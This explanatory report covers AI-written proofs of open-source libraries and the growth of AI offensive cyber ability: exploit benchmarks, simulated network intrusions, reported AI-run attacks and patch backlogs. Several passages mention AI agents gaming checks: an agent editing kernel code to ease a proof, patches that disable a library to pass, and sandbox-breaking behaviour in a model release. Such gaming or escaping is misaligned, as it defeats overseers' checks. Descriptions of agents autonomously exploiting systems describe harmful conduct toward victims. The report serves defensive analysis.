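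Some harnesses check for more than crashes. A harness for a compression library may compress the input, decompress the result and stop with an error if it differs from the original input. The proof then shows that decompression always restores the original input. The theorem also requires the program to finish, unlike the xv6 theorem, which a kernel that hung forever would satisfy.

Anyone can raise the 64 MB limit by generating a new statement and repeating the proof. The limit is already far above the input sizes fuzzers usually try, and some bugs appear only at that scale. Suppose a decoder turns each byte of input into 128 bytes of output, and uses a 32-bit number to work out how much memory the output needs. That number wraps round to 0 at 2³², which takes 32 MB of input. The decoder would then reserve far too little memory, and the proof would fail. If each byte produced only 64 bytes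 of output, the number would wrap at exactly 64 MB, just outside the theorem's range, and the proof could succeed despite the bug.

### Patching the library and proving it again

The finished proofs cover 239 entry points, or about two harnesses per library. A typical proof has about 600,000 lines of Rocq, and the total is 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026). People need to review only the harness, the theorem's statement and the models of the processor and of Linux.

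Claude also found hundreds of bugs. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* (2026) lists several that ordinary testing had missed for years:

- A counter that fell below zero could cause a decompressor to write outside its buffer.
- An image decoder failed only with about 64 MB of data and more than 2 GB of memory.
- libexpat, a popular parser for XML files, had a vulnerability.

When Claude finds a real bug, the theorem is false, so it can't be proved. Claude then patches the library, the pipeline generates a new statement for the patched program, and Claude proves that statement instead. Claude could make this proof easy with a patch that makes the library return immediately whatever the input. The library would then never crash, but it would also be useless.

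To discourage such patches, the OSS-Verify team lowered the agent's score for every patch and gave extra credit for proving which inputs the patch affected. For the decoder above, a good patch might reject files whose output would reach 2³² bytes, with a proof that files with smaller outputs decode exactly as before. The team also logged and audited all the patches. The audit matters because a patch that wrongly rejected some valid files could still satisfy the main theorem.

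The theorem applies to the patched library, so users benefit fully only after the maintainers accept the fix and users install it. In its much wider disclosure programme, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities by 2 November and knew of patches for only 629 of them.

Proving libraries in bulk has been demonstrated but is not yet repeatable. Lim and colleagues describe the pipeline in some detail but give no price per proof and no failure rate. The 239 entry points are all successes, so the figure doesn't show how often Claude failed. They list token use among the things that still need to come down, and RBC-Ukraine reports that Anthropic expects better models and reuse of proofs to reduce it. The proofs for 32 of the libraries are public, so outsiders can check them.

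### A safe harness and an unsafe library

A fuzz harness usually calls a few functions in a fixed order, and Lim and colleagues object that a proof about it covers only that way of using the library. They illustrate this with an invented library that opens a stream of data, reads from it and closes it. A simplified version of its read function looks like this:

```c
size_t read_some(stream *s, uint8_t *out, size_t len)
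{
    if (s->pos >= s->size) return 0;
    if (len > s->size) len = s->size;   /* wrong limit */
    memcpy(out, s->data + s->pos, len);
    s->pos += len;
    return len;
}
```

The function should limit `len` to the number of bytes that remain, which is `size` minus `pos`. Instead it uses the size of the whole stream.

1. A program opens a stream of 64 bytes, so `size` is 64 and `pos` is 0.
2. It reads 40 bytes, and `pos` becomes 40.
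3. It asks for another 40. Only 24 remain, but 40 is below 64, so the function copies all 40.
4. The last 16 bytes come from whatever lies beyond the stream in memory, which might be a password.

The fuzz harness opens the stream, reads up to 64 bytes once and closes it. `pos` is 0 during that read, so the wrong limit happens to equal the correct one. The harness is safe for every input, and Rocq would correctly accept a proof of this. But many programs read files in pieces, and any of them could trigger the bug.

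Lim and colleagues measured how much of each library the harnesses reach for 29 of the 32 libraries that have public proofs. On average, the harness called 22.1% of a library's public functions. It called 6.5% of them in cJSON, which reads a common data format, and 58.0% in the compression library zlib. These percentages understate how much code the proofs cover, because one public function may call many others internally. Fuzz harnesses also tend to target the functions attackers can reach most easily, those that read untrusted data. A proof about 6.5% of the functions may therefore remove much more than 6.5% of the risk, though nobody has measured this.

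### Covering every legal use

Calling the library's functions in random order would not solve the problem. A program that reads from a closed stream may crash, but that is the program's mistake and not the library's. Lim and colleagues propose a *verification harness*, which treats its input as a list of instructions and carries out only the legal ones. In their example, one byte selects an operation (open, read or close) and the next gives its argument. The harness keeps track of whether a stream is open and enforces a few rules:

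- It reads only from an open stream.
- It closes the current stream before opening another.
- It never uses a stream that failed to open.
- It never asks for more bytes than its own buffer can hold.

Every input now represents a legal series of calls, so a proof that the harness never crashes covers every series it can generate. A 70-byte input is enough to reveal the bug, with two bytes to request an open, 64 of data and two for each of two reads. The theorem is therefore false for this library, and an agent trying to prove it would have to deal with the bug.

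AI agents wrote these harnesses for the 29 libraries. One agent drafted the harness, and another wrote the rules about order in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "no read happens between a close and the next open". People then checked the results against the documentation. The average share of public functions called rose from 22.1% to 89.3%. Lim and colleagues left out the encryption libraries OpenSSL and Mbed TLS because each has more than 2,000 public functions, and a harness for them would be too large to review properly. They also report that fuzzing with the new harnesses exposed new bugs, but they don't say how many.

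Even their small example doesn't cover every legal use. Its argument is a single byte, so no stream can be longer than 255 bytes, and it never has two streams open at once. The new harness would miss a bug that appears only in long streams, though the original fuzz harness would catch it. Proving both harnesses would be sensible.

When such a harness forbids a legal call, the mistake is also harder to notice than when it allows an illegal one. An illegal call may crash the program, which makes the proof fail and leads somebody to investigate. Forbidding a legal call makes the proof easier, so the missing case may never be discovered.

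Lim and colleagues have not proved any of the new harnesses, and have published them as challenges for others. The proofs are harder because the harness can make any number of calls, and each call starts from whatever state the earlier ones left behind. The prover needs an invariant that holds after every legal series of calls. For a repaired stream library it is 0 ≤ pos ≤ size:

1. Opening a stream sets `pos` to 0, so the invariant holds.
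2. A read copies at most size − pos bytes and adds that number to `pos`, which therefore ends no higher than `size`.
3. With the bug, the second read takes `pos` from 40 to 80 in a stream of 64 bytes, and the invariant fails.

A real library may need an invariant, stated in terms of machine code, that covers linked data structures, which part of the program owns each buffer, and several internal modes. The agent also has to connect the harness's record of what is open with the library's state. The new harnesses would therefore test the skill Claude most lacked in the xv6 project, which was inventing the concepts that a manageable specification needs.

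### What "verified" covers

According to RBC-Ukraine, Anthropic stresses that verified software is not free of bugs and that each guarantee applies only to the properties, inputs and assumptions in its proof. The current proofs cover only single-threaded RISC-V programs with all their libraries built in, running on a model of Linux.

These limits are a fair reply to the charge that OSS-Verify claims too much, but they don't remove the gap in coverage. They are also easy to omit. In the full headline, Smith describes Claude as verifying 123 libraries but doesn't mention harnesses. A developer who chose cJSON because it was "verified" might rely on a function that its harness never calls. Lim and colleagues warn that the label could create "a false sense of assurance". A more accurate label would name the functions, the largest input and the build that the proof covers.

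Proved code can also depend on unproved code. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes describes fuzzing a verified Lean version of zlib and finding a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs need to run. The overflow doesn't contradict the theorem about zlib, because the runtime was in the trusted base, but it matters to anyone who runs the program. Other Lean programs may use the same faulty code. OSS-Verify has an advantage here because its theorems cover the whole compiled program, including any supporting code built into it.

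Will Wilson, who runs the software-testing company Antithesis, points out that a proof can't protect against hardware failures or users' mistakes. According to an Inc. Russia news summary, Antithesis spent millions of dollars on formal verification, then found more defects in the verified code through its own tests. Antithesis benefits commercially from the view that proofs are not enough. Without details of the defects, we also can't tell whether the specifications left something out or an assumption was wrong. Either explanation would support Regehr's advice to keep testing proved code.

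### People in charge of the specification

In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026) took more control over what to prove. They verified part of liblzma, the compression library behind the widely used xz-utils tools. For each function in that part, people wrote a contract (a specification like the one for `copy`), and agents wrote the proofs.

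An agent could edit only its own proof file and could never change a contract. If it concluded that a goal was impossible to prove, it had to report the exact change it wanted, why the change was unavoidable and why it was true of the C code. If a person approved the change, a coordinating agent applied it and started other agents to repair any proofs it broke. These rules would have prevented the shortcut in the xv6 project, where an agent changed the kernel's code to make a claim easier to prove.

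The proofs took 1,595 agent sessions over 70 days. The number of completed function proofs is 27 in the paper's abstract but 22 in its introduction. The largest proof is 183,268 lines long and covers a function with 338 lines of C, or about 540 lines of proof per line of code. Rocq could take hours to check a single file, so the team built a tool that cut unfinished parts out of a large proof and gave each to a different agent. Agents later rewrote the slowest proofs, and most of the files they worked on became at least 30% faster to check.

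Shlyakhtun and colleagues found one fault in the decoder. When the input is empty, the decoder adds zero to a null pointer, which is a pointer to nothing, and subtracts one null pointer from another. This rarely causes harm in practice, but the C standard doesn't define the result, so a compiler may assume these operations never happen.

Each liblzma theorem covers every call that meets the function's contract, which is much closer to what Lim and colleagues want than covering a fixed series of calls. In other ways, the liblzma theorems are weaker than those from OSS-Verify. They don't show that the functions always finish or that separately written contracts fit together. They also apply to C source code in which the team rewrote the main decoding function because their tools could not handle its unusual loop.

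| | OSS-Verify | Verification harnesses | liblzma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what to prove | The developers who wrote the fuzz harness | AI agents, with human review | People |
| Calls covered | Those the fuzz harness makes | Legal series that the harness can generate | Any that meet the function's contract |
| Code covered | Compiled program | Compiled program | C source, partly rewritten |
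| Proofs so far | 239 entry points | None | 22 or 27 functions |

liblzma is also a reminder that attackers don't always need a flaw in the code. In 2024 somebody planted a backdoor in xz-utils through the machinery that builds and releases it. A proof about the decoder's source code could not have prevented this.

### Deciding what to prove

Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that once AI could write proofs, the difficulty would move to specifications. Many people who do this work now say it has. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that most of the human labour went into statements and definitions, which needed dozens of rounds of review. For a full cryptographic protocol, somebody may have to audit a thousand lines of Lean. Succinct still found this much easier than checking by hand every argument in the paper Claude was formalising.

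*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example of how far a model can get without an agreed specification. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalise one of the company's software kits. From a couple of short prompts, Claude produced 16 proposed code changes that fixed bugs, including timing errors. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but argue that such a run can't establish that the code is correct. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in the work remaining difficult. However, the SWE-Proof results support their argument, because Claude gained nothing there from specifications it wrote itself.

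A test described in Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) separates the two skills more directly. It used 21 known logic bugs, in which a program breaks one of its own rules, such as by returning the wrong answer. Claude Mythos 5 had to write an informal proof, in ordinary language, that the code obeyed its rules, and to find an input that broke them. It found 8 of the bugs when it had to work out the rules from the code, and all 21 when the researchers supplied the relevant rule.

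The gap probably overstates the problem, since being told which rule to check also gives a strong hint about where the bug is. Models are also quickly getting better at inferring the rules. With a different method, careful review of the source code, Claude Opus 4.5 found 5 of the bugs without being given the rules, and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of this improvement may come from memory, because newer models recalled most of the bugs disclosed before 2025. But among the nine bugs no model recalled, the number found still rose from one to five.

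AI systems may therefore end up writing most specifications as well. June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who worked on the seL4 proof and now run the verification company Proofcraft, warn that this could give developers a false sense of security, according to Inc. Russia. A model can make the same mistake about a program's purpose in both the code and the specification, and the proof will still succeed. The liblzma team's method guards against this, but it needs people who can judge every contract, and there are few such people.

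Some properties can be checked without writing a new specification for each function. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* reports that volunteers and researchers had added hand-written contracts to only a small fraction of Rust's standard library when progress stalled around October 2025. A team at Amazon's cloud division then built Autoharness, which generates a harness for each eligible function and checks the function on symbolic inputs, which stand for all possible values at once. This suits Rust because a function classed as safe must never break memory safety, whatever its caller passes in. The C function `copy` can't guarantee that because it can't check the size of its buffers.

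Rules specific to a program's purpose will remain harder to automate. Metz adds in *Cyber Defence* that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use an application. Attackers don't need a complete list of rules, because a single broken one may be enough. In Anthropic's test, Claude Mythos 5 found 11 of the 21 bugs by reviewing the source code without a specification.

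## How fast AI exploitation has spread

After finding a flaw, an attacker needs a working exploit and usually has to get through several more systems before reaching anything valuable. AI systems acquired these abilities gradually, and attackers began using them before any AI could carry out a whole attack alone.

| Ability | Demonstrated by | Repeatable by | Widespread by November 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
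| Finding unknown flaws | February 2026 | During 2026 | Nearly, among defenders |
| Writing working exploits | April 2026 | August 2026 | Only for simple flaws, if at all |
| Completing a whole intrusion | April 2026, in simulation | August 2026, in simulation | No |
| Use by criminals or states | 2025 | August 2026 | Perhaps as an assistant, but not working alone |

These are the latest plausible dates, since earlier cases may have gone unreported. The known prices are for test tasks, so the cost of an exploit against a well-defended product is still unclear.

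### Finding flaws and writing exploits

In February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 previously unknown high-severity flaws in open-source libraries with little or no prompting, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026). By November, Mythos 5.2 could rediscover 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities in an Anthropic test, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Opus 5.5 scored 81.3% with its safeguards switched off.

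Tests on published vulnerabilities may overstate the ability of newer models, which can remember some of them from training. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) also notes that the two models were roughly level on Anthropic's other security tests. Mozilla's experience with Firefox is better evidence. A Mozilla engineer told Anthropic that each round of scanning with Claude had left fewer and subtler bugs, yet Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the results of Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also offers the model's bug-finding to business customers, so defenders are close to using it routinely.

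A count of flaws doesn't show how dangerous they are. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that 14 of 27 findings from an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, had the wrong severity rating, and 13 of those were rated too high.

Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits worried Anthropic more. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model could turn separate vulnerabilities into complete attacks. One test gave it five attempts at each of 50 known vulnerabilities in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. Every attempt started from a known crash, so the test measured exploit writing separately from flaw finding. In 181 of the 250 attempts (72.4%), Mythos Preview produced an exploit that could run code of the attacker's choice, though an attacker would still have to get past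 the browser's other defences. When Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, it gave access to selected defenders through Project Glasswing instead of releasing it generally (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*).

Other models soon reached a similar level. CAISI (2026), the American government's centre for testing AI, tested models on a benchmark of 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. By August, the most capable models could exploit 20 of the 41, on average, to run code of their choice. By November, Mythos 5.2 had solved almost all of the same benchmark, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi's commentary on Anthropic's safety report. It also solved 341 of the 869 tasks in a larger benchmark, which includes some impossible tasks.

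### A 32-step attack on a simulated network

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' attack skills since 2023. Its simpler tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a prepared system and retrieve hidden text. No model could complete an expert-level challenge before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

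A real intrusion needs many such successes in a row. To test this, AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines in four connected sections. The attack has 32 steps, from surveying the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, so it doesn't have to break in.

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. A newer version of Mythos Preview that AISI received later succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version also completed Cooling Tower, a range focused on industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had never completed it. With only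 ten attempts per version, the rise from three to six could be partly luck, but the success on Cooling Tower suggests a real improvement.

Small differences in the reliability of each step have a large effect on whether a long attack succeeds. If every step has the same chance p of success and a single failure ends the attack, the chance of completing all 32 steps is p³².

- To succeed in 30% of attempts, a model needs p ≈ 96.3%, or about one failure in 27 steps.
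- To succeed in 60% of attempts, it needs p ≈ 98.4%, or about one failure in 63 steps.

Real steps vary in difficulty, and an agent can often retry after a failure, but the calculation shows how a model that seems only slightly more reliable on single tasks can complete twice as many attacks.

### Doubling times

AISI also estimates how quickly models are becoming able to complete longer tasks. For each task in a set of self-contained challenges, it records or estimates how long a human expert would take. It then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes.

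In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Over a year, 16 minutes would grow to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and 94 minutes at the faster one.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, but AISI could not measure precisely by how much because its tasks were too easy. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt under the same limit, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. AISI does not know whether these results are an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

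The estimates have other weaknesses. AISI timed experts on only just over a third of the tasks, and few models have led the field. But the 4.7-month estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any one model is left out. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from software engineering tests by METR, a research non-profit.

### Networks with nobody defending them

AISI's simulated networks are easier targets than many real ones. They have no staff watching for intruders and no defensive software, and a model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. In a well-run company, an intruder who set off alarms might lose access after a few steps. CAISI points out that The Last Ones also contains a deliberately built route to the goal, which a real network may not have.

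AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has access. That is still serious because many organisations have networks like this. AISI plans to add active defences to future tests.

By August, four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones, and the two best had succeeded in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts, according to CAISI. The testers had switched off safeguards that ordinary users would face.

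Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two OpenAI models:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the difficulty levels are only a rough guide. The improvement was large at every level except the highest.

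OpenAI says Astra meets the company's "Critical" threshold, meaning that with the right tools and access it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Anthropic says Mythos 5.2 does not meet Anthropic's highest threshold, which requires a model to carry out whole operations on its own, develop new methods of attack and keep its access as defenders respond. The two statements aren't directly comparable because the thresholds differ. thezvi reasonably asks what test result would have changed Anthropic's mind.

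### A success signal without a specification

Attacking software has one large advantage over proving it correct, because nobody has to write a specification first. For example, if an attacker controls the length that a program passes to the `copy` function and a long input crashes the program, something is clearly wrong, even if nobody has defined what `copy` should do. The attacker's goal is also easy to check, since an exploit either gives control of the machine or doesn't.

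AISI's tests also give clear verdicts, because a model either retrieves the hidden text or fails to. A developer could use these results as rewards in reinforcement learning, as developers of theorem provers use a proof checker's verdicts. Proof-writing, where the verdicts are equally clear, has also improved quickly. Mediasat reports that about 1,000 agents running Claude Fable 5.2 formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, compared with 11 days for an earlier effort that used far fewer agents.

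Attackers get limited feedback from trying exploits, because a failed exploit doesn't show that a program is safe. A proof, by contrast, covers every input included in its statement. Failed attempts against a real system may also alert its owner. An agent writing a proof can fail thousands of times without harm.

The signal is also much weaker for logic bugs, which may cause no crash. Anthropic solved this in its study of 21 known logic bugs by comparing the software with and without each bug's eventual fix. An attempt succeeded if the model submitted an input that made the two versions behave differently, as Help Net Security explains. Claude Mythos 5 had three runs at each bug and could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run.

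Claude found 11 bugs by reviewing source code, and 20 when the researchers told it which rule the code broke. AI-assisted fuzzing found no bugs without the rule and one with it, so the improvement came from the model's reasoning about the code rather than from trying more inputs.

A published security fix helps attackers in a similar way, because it often reveals which rule the old code broke. This probably makes newly fixed flaws easier targets for AI than unknown ones until every system has installed the fix.

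The same study also found flaws that nobody had disclosed before:

- A flaw in macOS could let a local user take full control of the machine.
- A flaw in Caliptra, a security component built into chips, could let it run firmware that it had not verified.
- The Linux eBPF verifier, which checks whether small programs can run safely inside the kernel, had more than 100 bugs.
- The Rust compiler had several dozen faults in its type checks. One let code written entirely in safe Rust access memory that the program had already freed.

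Claude found the Rust and eBPF bugs by trying to write informal proofs that the code was correct. Skill at writing proofs can therefore help attackers as well as defenders. Both tools are supposed to guarantee that other code is safe, so a bug in either could affect many programs.

### Attacks on real targets

The espionage campaign that used Claude Code showed in 2025 that attackers could hand much of an operation to an AI agent. Reports of similar attacks have since multiplied. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public list of reported attacks, gives these totals:

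| Year | Reported attacks involving AI | Attacks in which AI did some of the work itself |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 |

AI only assisted a person in 197 of the 289 cases. It ran the attack semi-autonomously in 67 and on its own in 25. AI use is listed as confirmed in about half the cases, and only 57 were reported by two or more independent publishers.

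The share of published reports in which AI did some of the attack work rose from 16% in 2025 to 45% in 2026. Greater interest in AI could explain part of the rise, and security firms may prefer to write about autonomous attacks, but such a large change probably reflects a real shift in how attackers use AI.

In November 2026 Google's threat researchers described the first case they had seen of attackers finding and exploiting vulnerabilities with no person involved. They found an exposed server running a system named exploit_agent, which wrote exploits for newly patched flaws in popular web applications and launched them. The operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). The system was labelled a pilot in a configuration note.

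The headline of Otto's *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (2026) slightly overstates Google's evidence. Google described automatic discovery and exploitation, but somebody still had to set up the system. The server also held scripts for use after a break-in, but their presence doesn't prove that the AI carried out that stage by itself.

Other attackers use ready-made tools. On 13 November the FBI warned that various attackers had been using ARTEX, an open-source AI framework for security testing, since at least August. Their targets included organisations in finance, government, healthcare and energy. ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) quotes an FBI statement that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations against several targets at once. If so, attackers no longer need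 specialists to repeat this kind of attack, whereas experts still directed the largest software proofs.

Attackers have used similar tools elsewhere. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) covers one of three campaigns that the security company TrendAI analysed. Business Standard's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* describes an attacker who used a modified version of another framework, PentAGI, to scan organisations in Asia for vulnerabilities from late August to early October.

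Government counts of attacks by AI agents are still small. Switzerland has confirmed its first five, four of which succeeded, including two against operators of critical infrastructure (The Hacker News, *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators*, 2026). Five cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and defenders are less likely to notice failed attacks.

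Some AI attacks don't depend on software flaws. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) reports that India's cyber-security agency, CERT-In, warned of attackers who abused trusted business processes to trigger unauthorised payments. Proving that the payment software was memory-safe would probably not have prevented these attacks.

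### How much of the increase is due to AI

Google found that disclosures of vulnerabilities and exploits nearly doubled between January and August 2026. These totals include exploits that people wrote without AI. If vulnerabilities and exploits rose by about the same proportion, attackers had exploits for roughly the same share of disclosed vulnerabilities as before.

Defenders' use of AI may also have contributed indirectly to the growth in exploits. Defenders use AI to find flaws, and Anthropic alone had reported more than 5,000 by early November. Each public fix then reveals a flaw that attackers can exploit on systems that lack the fix.

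Google counted 22 zero-day exploits, which target flaws that have no fix yet, in August 2026, compared with an average of 8 a month in 2025. Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Google phát hiện cuộc tấn công hoàn toàn tự động bằng AI*, a Vietnamese news report, gives the average for 2026 as 11 a month. If that average covers January to August, the first seven months averaged about 9.4. August could be the start of a sharp rise or a single unusual month, and better detection could also have raised the count.

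AI's effect on speed is easier to see in individual cases. ETV Bharat reports that attackers' AI agents were writing and launching exploits within hours of a patch. Attackers studied patches long before AI, but an agent can do this continuously and for many products at once. Such cases don't show how much the typical delay has changed. Measuring that would require comparable times from disclosure to first exploitation for 2025 and 2026, with AI-written exploits counted separately.

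Many supposed exploits don't work. After the developers of PHP, a common web programming language, fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of faulty exploits appeared online, and defenders had to check each one. A clear success signal helps only people who test their exploits before publishing them.

Google's researchers also found that the basic methods of intrusion have not changed: attackers still rely on stolen passwords and unpatched systems. Current AI frameworks "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to detect, so alert staff might stop some of the attacks that succeed on AISI's ranges, which have no defenders.

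### How quickly open models catch up

Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and remove its safeguards, so the time these models take to match the best closed ones is a useful measure of how quickly attack skills spread. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts this lag at 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

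The lower figure comes from self-contained tasks, on which GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February. The higher figure comes from simulated networks, where GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI is more confident in the first comparison because it has many more tasks than networks.

Open models are also cheaper. At the developers' list prices, a full-length attempt at a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus, but the extra attempts would not help much if the model kept getting stuck at the same step.

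Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts. It averaged 17 steps, one more than Opus 4.6, which suggests it was about five months behind the leading closed models. It was much further behind at writing exploits. In CAISI's browser test, it never managed to run code of its choice, while the leading closed models did so on about half the vulnerabilities. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting these attacks.

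If open models stay 4 to 7 months behind, an open model should match Mythos Preview's April results between August and November 2026. August looks too optimistic for writing complete exploits, which Kimi K3 failed to do. AISI also warns that the past gap may not predict how soon open models can repeat such a large jump.

Some attackers use leading models instead of waiting for open ones to catch up. Google found exploit_agent connected to several leading models as well as local ones, and Mediasat reports that hackers used the coding agent Cursor to attack seven companies in August. Criminals also break into companies' cloud accounts and resell access to AI models, sometimes running up more than $100,000 in charges in a day. Stolen access lets attackers use new models almost as soon as they are released, although they still have to get past the developers' safeguards.

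## From found flaw to installed fix

Defenders can use AI systems to find and fix flaws without waiting for proofs. A patch only has to remove one flaw and leave the rest of the program working, so it doesn't need a full specification. AI systems were writing such patches by the summer of 2025. But people still have to review, release and install each patch, and these steps now take far longer than writing it.

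### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the American military's research agency, held the final of its two-year AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Seven teams entered systems that had to find and patch flaws in real C and Java projects without human help. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in the code.

Suppose one of these had been the faulty `copy` loop, with `i <= n` in place of `i < n`. A system of this kind would typically deal with it as follows:

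1. It finds an input that makes the program crash when memory checks are switched on. The input may come from fuzzing, or from a language model that has read the code.
2. A language model reads the crash report and the code, and changes the loop test to `i < n`.
3. The system rebuilds the program and runs the same input again to confirm that the crash has gone.
4. It runs the project's own tests to check that the patch hasn't broken anything else.

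The two highest-placed teams combined fuzzing with language models, while Theori, which came third, relied mostly on the models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% at the semifinal a year earlier. These combined counts don't show how well any single system did. Patches took 45 minutes on average.

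The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, six in C and 12 in Java. *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, by the second-place team, Trail of Bits, lists 11 patches for these flaws, all in Java. The numbers are small, but the lack of patches for the C flaws is a notable weakness because memory errors are most common in C.

DARPA put the average cost at $152 per task, counting each success of any kind as a task, such as a demonstrated crash, a patch or an assessment of a bug report. The whole final cost $359,000 in computing and model use, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw that a team patched. The $8,300 includes the cost of finding the flaws and of several teams working on the same ones.

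Automated patching was repeatable by August 2025, at least for planted flaws, because several teams had patched flaws at a known cost. Evidence that exploit writing was repeatable came about a year later.

Adoption has been slower. All seven teams agreed to open-source their systems, and DARPA offered $1.4 million more for using them on important real programs. By March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the SQLite database engine, and had earned $830,000 of that money, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Companies that run critical infrastructure have been harder to persuade, and Theori had signed agreements with fewer than five of them. Some companies thought their own security staff were sufficient, and others wanted the help but couldn't get permission to use it. Trail of Bits did better with medical devices, working with the American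 health department to fix many flaws.

### Reports and fixes in Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, and they found flaws on a much larger scale. Within about a month, the roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox.

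Partners like Mozilla can fix their own code. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. The May figures below for reports and fixes come from a copy of Anthropic's public dashboard posted to a security mailing list, Openwall (2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
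| Fixed by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a fix doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without a fix tripled. Maintainers fixed 532 flaws in those 164 days, or about three a day. At that rate, the backlog would take nearly four years to clear even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

The backlog overstates the danger, because some of the reports don't describe real vulnerabilities. Outside security firms checked 6,376 findings and confirmed 94.2% of them, but Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without that check. Maintainers also rate the flaws as less serious than Claude does. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found that Claude rated 91.5% of the findings scored by both as high or critical, while maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings.

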